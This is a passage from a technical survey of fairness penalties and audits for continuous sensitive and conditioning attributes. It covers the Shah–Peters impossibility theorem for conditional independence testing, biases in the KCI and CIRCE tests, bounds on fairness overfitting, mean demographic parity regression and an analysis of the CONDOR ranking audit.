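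Few people in a dataset have exactly the same value of a continuous S, so Kong and colleagues estimate each conditional distribution by giving more weight to people with nearby values. Their training method, FREM, uses a kernel class for 𝒱. The best test function in this class has a formula, so FREM does not need an adversary to find it.

They also prove a guarantee for predictors later built on Z. The average absolute difference between the mean prediction at each age and the overall mean is at most the EIPM plus twice the error with which 𝒱 can approximate the predictor. If 𝒱 contains functions with slope at most 1, an EIPM of 0.01 limits this difference to 0.03 for any predictor with slope at most 3. Comparing means alone would miss a predictor that gives every 40-year-old a middling score and gives 70-year-olds either very high or very low scores with the same average. A small EIPM limits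 this kind of disparity too, because the distance of a score from the middle is also a function of Z with slope at most 3.

Kong and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than existing methods for continuous attributes, but their main criterion is demographic parity. A version for conditional parity would compare P(Z | S,F) with P(Z | F). If S and F are both continuous, such as age and income, the estimate would have to rely on people who are close in both, and there are far fewer of them than people who are close in only one.

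## What finite data allow a penalty or an audit to establish

Methods for a continuous F rely on people with nearby values of F, using a kernel, a regression, a neural network or bins. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that doing so always involves an assumption about how the data vary with F.

### The impossibility theorem

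In a test of conditional independence, a false alarm is a rejection of conditional independence when it holds. The test's power against a dependent distribution is the probability that it rejects when the data come from that distribution. Suppose a test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution. Shah and Peters prove that if F is continuous, the test's power is at most 5% against every dependent distribution, whatever the sample size. Rejecting at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, would do as well. The theorem holds even if all the variables are bounded.

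He and colleagues give an example of this difficulty. Let F be standard normal, let D be its thirtieth decimal digit, and let A and B each equal D plus separate noise with variance 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.89, and neither has any visible relation to F. But F determines D, and only independent noise remains once D is known, so A ⊥ B | F, and a test that rejects conditional independence here is wrong. A test that is valid for every distribution must limit such false rejections whichever decimal place D comes from.

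To prove this for a binary S, we start with the lender who favours men by 20 points at every income and divide the income scale into a billion bands that are equally common among applicants. For each band, we toss a coin, weighted by the share of men at that income, to decide whether everyone in the band is a man or a woman. The lender decides as before. Income determines sex in this invented population, so conditional parity holds trivially. A sample of 1,000 applicants has a 0.05% chance of containing two people from the same band. Averaged over the coin tosses, samples without such a pair have exactly the same distribution in both populations. A valid test rejects at most 5% of samples from the invented populations, so it rejects at most 5.05% of samples from the original one. This bound falls towards 5% as the bands get narrower.

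The theorem does not apply to a discrete F, because people share its values. If a man and a woman are at the same level, F does not determine sex. A tester can also run an ordinary independence test within each level. But a discrete F with very many levels is almost as hard to test as a continuous one. By the same argument, the power of a valid test is at most 5% plus the chance that two people in the sample share a level. For 100 people spread evenly over 100,000 levels, that limit is about 10%.

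### What a penalty near zero proves

Training is still possible despite the theorem, because a gradient step does not need a false alarm rate. But a developer usually wants to show that a model is fair, and a similar construction rules that out. Suppose a fair lender tosses a coin for each applicant. A second lender tosses one coin for each narrow income band to decide whether to approve all the men and none of the women in that band, or the reverse. Its ΔCF is 100 points. Yet in a sample with no two people from the same band, each of its decisions is an independent coin toss, whatever the applicant's sex, so no penalty or audit can distinguish the two lenders using such a sample.

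A penalty near zero is therefore evidence of fairness only if the difference in treatment varies slowly with F. This assumption is often reasonable for income, since few people would expect a bank to favour men at $50,001 and women at $50,002. It is less obviously reasonable when F combines many variables.

Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, make the assumption explicit. The tester specifies a "prior set", a class of distributions that vary smoothly enough with F. Error bounds for kernel ridge regression show where two conditional distributions differ by more than estimation error can explain. Applied to credit limits for men and women, the test would return the incomes at which the limits differ, with a guaranteed false alarm rate for every distribution in the prior set. Because nobody knows the constants that define this set and the bounds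 are very conservative, Massiani and colleagues replace the bounds with a heuristic bootstrap in practice.

Even with unlimited data, a finite checklist of fairness criteria can miss differences between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider criteria that each compare the average of some function of people's features in two groups. If the features have different distributions in the two groups, any finite checklist that the data satisfy omits some criterion that fails. Under a smoothness condition, the largest possible remaining violation shrinks as the designer adds well-chosen criteria.

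However, the model may not use the function that fails. When decisions are yes-or-no and S is binary, comparing the two groups' approval rates at each level of F is a complete check. The theorem matters more for a data owner who releases a representation Z, because the recipients choose which functions of Z to compute.

### False alarms from auxiliary regressions

He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain why conditional independence tests so often fail on ordinary data. They blame the auxiliary regressions. If the tester knows the true conditional means and the kernels have a maximum of 1, a valid test rejects when

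$$\mathrm{KCI}_n>32\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n-1}},$$

where α is the permitted false alarm rate. Its power against any fixed dependence approaches 1 as the sample grows. The threshold is far too cautious for practical use. With α = 5% and 10,000 people it is 0.55, while KCI itself cannot exceed 1. But the existence of such a test means that the impossibility comes entirely from having to estimate the conditional means.

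A tester who uses CIRCE and knows just one of the two conditional distributions can prove unfairness, but not fairness. For example, knowing the true share of men at each income would let the tester rule out the invented populations in the proof, where that share is always 0% or 100%, but not the lender who tosses one coin per band.

Errors in the regressions matter more as the test sample grows. Suppose that at every income half of the applicants are men, and a lender approves half of the men and half of the women, but the regressions overestimate both the approval rate and the share of men by five percentage points. The average product of the residuals is then 0.0025 instead of zero. Its standard error is about 0.25/√n, so the bias has little effect with 1,000 applicants. With 40,000 it is two standard errors, and a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about half the time. With 160,000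 the test almost always does. Shah and Peters require the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n for GCM, the test based on this average. This condition is fairly mild, since it holds if each regression's typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

KCI needs more training data, as He and colleagues found in simulations. They used the earlier problem in which two variables A and B are functions of F plus noise, but set the correlation between the noise terms to either zero or sin(βF), where β controls how quickly the dependence changes with F. With a test sample of 200 people, false alarms rose sharply at some length scales of the kernel on F when the regressions had only 200 training examples, but stayed under control at every length scale when they had 1,000.

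The same length scale strongly affects power. He et al. choose the one that maximizes the estimated KCI divided by its standard deviation. At β = 3, KCI with this length scale rarely missed the dependence, while standard KCI often did and GCM failed to detect it. But when the regressions are poor, this procedure can select a kernel that picks up dependence between the regression errors.

They also tested a three-dimensional F, again with 200 people for the regressions and 200 for the test. The target false alarm rate was 5%.

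| Components of F that matter | False alarms | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The same one for A, B and their dependence | 21% | 0% |
| A different one for each | 10% | 8% |

If both regressions use the same component, their errors tend to occur at the same values of F and look like dependence. This can easily happen in a fairness audit, since income may predict both a person's sex and the model's decision.

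A test on photographs shows how much the conclusion can depend on the regression. It checked whether one region of a face helps to predict age once the rest of the photograph is known. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggests that the region is not needed. When He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region they masked, although the photographs were the same.

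### Why a good penalty can be a poor test

CIRCE is useful for regularization but generally much worse than KCI as a test, according to He and colleagues. Pogodin and colleagues (2024) explain that CIRCE centres only one side, which leaves a larger bias when the regression is imperfect, as in the earlier fair lender example (−0.012 instead of 0.0009).

Even a constant bias in a test's statistic can cause a false alarm, because the test compares the statistic with a threshold, but a constant bias does not affect training. A bias that varies with the model can reduce accuracy or leave some unfairness, but the designer can measure both on other data. The designer can therefore train with CIRCE, which needs no regression of Z on F, and use both regressions to check the finished model.

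Pogodin and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce false alarms. One is to estimate a conditional mean twice, on separate halves of the data, so that the two estimates do not share the same errors. Another is to use additional data for the regressions, which need orders of magnitude more data than the test statistic. In a fairness audit, records that contain only S and F would help. For example, employment statistics by sex and occupation could improve the estimate of P(S | F) if they described the same population. They report that the resulting test, SplitKCI, reduces false alarms but is far from eliminating them.

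### Fairness overfitting

After training, the penalty's value on the training data is also a biased measure of fairness, because the model was selected partly to make that value small. In the interview example, only 25 women applied for construction jobs. A model could give these women the same interview rate as the men and still have a gap of 8 points or more among new applicants.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure this effect as the gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They compare samples of the same size, so both absolute gaps are subject to the upward bias that small samples cause. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, an ordinary network and three networks with fairness penalties all had larger gaps on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties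 made this difference slightly smaller than the ordinary network's, while others made it up to twice as large.

For equalized odds, they add the gaps for the two outcomes and prove a bound on the expected overfitting. In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\sqrt{2n\;E\!\left[\frac{1}{(n_{\min}+2)^2}\right] I(W;D)},$$

where n is the number of training examples and n_min is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome. I(W;D) is the mutual information between the trained weights W and the training data D. It is zero if training ignores the data and grows as the network memorizes them.

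In the Adult training set of 30,162 people, the smallest combination of sex and income is high-earning women, with about 1,100 people. If the weights carried one nat of information about the data, the bound would be 0.22. It would be 0.033 if the four combinations were equal in size. If F replaced Y, the bound would depend in the same way on the smallest combination of group and level of F, which could contain far fewer than 1,100 people if F were occupation, with 14 levels.

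A network's weights can carry far more than one nat of information, which makes this bound useless in many cases. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive a second one. They pair people and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair to train on. The bound depends on how much the difference in fairness between the two halves reveals about the coin tosses. It followed the measured overfitting closely on COMPAS and Adult, but each point on their graphs took 1,050 runs. A designer who has held-out data can measure the overfitting directly.

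Because their bounds are smallest when the groups are the same size, Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every mini-batch from each group. These are the demographic parity gaps on COMPAS test data, with gender as the sensitive attribute:

| Penalty | 250 training records: ordinary, balanced | 2,500 training records: ordinary, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between group averages | 5.6, 4.2 points | 2.6, 0.3 points |
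| HSIC | 10.1, 5.9 points | 9.8, 0.8 points |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8, 10.6 points | 13.6, 12.6 points |

Balancing helped in every case, but probably not mainly by reducing overfitting. Overfitting should shrink as data are added, yet with ordinary batches the HSIC gap was almost the same at 250 and 2,500 records, and the first two penalties gained most from balancing with the larger training set. For HSIC, a stronger penalty is a likely explanation. For a yes-or-no decision, the HSIC penalty is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), where p is the male share of the batch, so balancing batches that were 80% male multiplies the penalty for the same gap by 2.4 at the same λ.

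### Regressions that follow a changing model

Unlike DCFR and CIRCE, some penalties require a regression of the model's output. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* minimizes the variance of h(S) = E[Ŷ | S], the average prediction at each value of the sensitive attribute. Because h changes as the model trains, fitting h is nested inside training the model, which makes this a bilevel problem.

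It might seem that the program has to track how the fitted regression responds to each change in the predictor, but the gradient turns out to be simple. If μ is the overall average prediction, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(h(S))=2E\big[(h(S)-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta h(S)\big]=2E\big[(h(S)-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta\hat Y\big].$$

The second equality holds because ∇h(S) is the average of ∇Ŷ among people with the same S. The program can therefore hold h fixed during the predictor's step. If predictions at someone's age are above average, the step pushes that person's prediction down.

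The method alternates between two steps:

1. Update a regression network that predicts Ŷ from S, starting from its previous weights.
2. Hold that network fixed and take one gradient step on the predictor.

If the regression falls behind the predictor, the predictor follows an outdated gradient, as LAFTR's encoder does when its adversary is out of date. A second version of the method differentiates through several regression updates, which takes more time and memory.

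In a simulation with a known answer, the first version closely followed the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On 21 datasets, with 11 random seeds each, the second version most often had the lowest error at all three limits on unfairness. Another test used the crime data with a ten-dimensional sensitive attribute covering ethnicity, age, birthplace and language. Both versions did well there, but an HSIC penalty did too, so the extra regression had no clear advantage.

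The same derivation works with a conditioning variable. The penalty becomes the average of (E[Ŷ | S,F] − E[Ŷ | F])², and its gradient is

$$2E\big[(E[\hat Y\mid S,F]-E[\hat Y\mid F])\,\nabla_\theta\hat Y\big].$$

The penalty requires two regressions that must be updated as the model changes. For a binary S, it equals the average of p(F)(1 − p(F)) times the squared gap between the groups' mean predictions at each level of F, so it also gives little weight to levels where one group is rare. The paper's experiments do not include a conditioning variable.

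### Auditing a finished model

An audit should use people whose data was not used to train the model or choose λ. The regressions inside the audit can also overfit, so the mean demographic parity experiments fit h on one part of the test data, compute the variance on the rest, and rotate the parts so that everyone contributes to the result.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes CONDOR, an audit for rankings produced by a system whose workings are hidden. CONDOR uses kernel ridge regression to predict the ranking and the sensitive attributes from the legitimate features, then removes the predicted part of each. It measures the remaining association with a distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1. It computes the p-value with a conditional randomization test, using 1,000 artificial copies of the sensitive attributes drawn from an estimate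 of P(S | F).

Ferrara compared CONDOR with KCI, partial distance correlation and conditional mutual information. On simulated rankings of 1,000 people, CONDOR detected direct influence of the sensitive attributes and raised no false alarms. KCI raised false alarms in two settings with more features, and partial distance correlation rejected the null hypothesis in almost every setting. On COMPAS and Adult, Ferrara added a controlled amount of bias to the rankings, and conditional mutual information did not respond properly as the bias grew. When Ferrara replaced the sensitive attribute with random noise, which cannot influence a ranking, CONDOR correctly detected no influence, but KCI and partial distance correlation still rejected the null hypothesis.

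These results do not show that distance correlation is a better measure than KCI. CONDOR converts each table of residual similarities K into squared distances K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij and subtracts row and column averages. The result is simply −2HKH, where H is the matrix that subtracts those averages. CONDOR's score therefore equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_R H K_S H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_R H K_R H)\;\mathrm{tr}(K_S H K_S H)}},$$

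where K_R and K_S are the residual similarities for the ranking and the sensitive attributes. This is the same as the normalized KCI statistic that Ferrara describes as a baseline. With the same kernels and ridge parameter, the two scores are identical. The differences must come from the software's settings or from the p-values, which the KCI baseline obtained from a chi-squared approximation instead of artificial copies. Those copies are only as good as the estimate of P(S | F), so CONDOR does not escape the regression problem either.

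CONDOR's score also has no weight on F, so opposite biases can cancel. For example, the university whose two equal departments favour opposite sexes would score zero. Ferrara proves that conditional independence makes the score zero, but this example shows that a zero score does not imply conditional independence. The claim that passing the audit "rules out direct discrimination" is therefore too strong, even with unlimited data.

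A test may also fail to reject because the sample is too small. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. When F has only a few levels, a confidence interval for the gap at each level gives similar information. In the interview example, the 40-point gap among construction applicants has a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 56 points. If the 25 women had been interviewed at the same 60% rate as the 475 men, the interval would still run from about −20 to +20 points.
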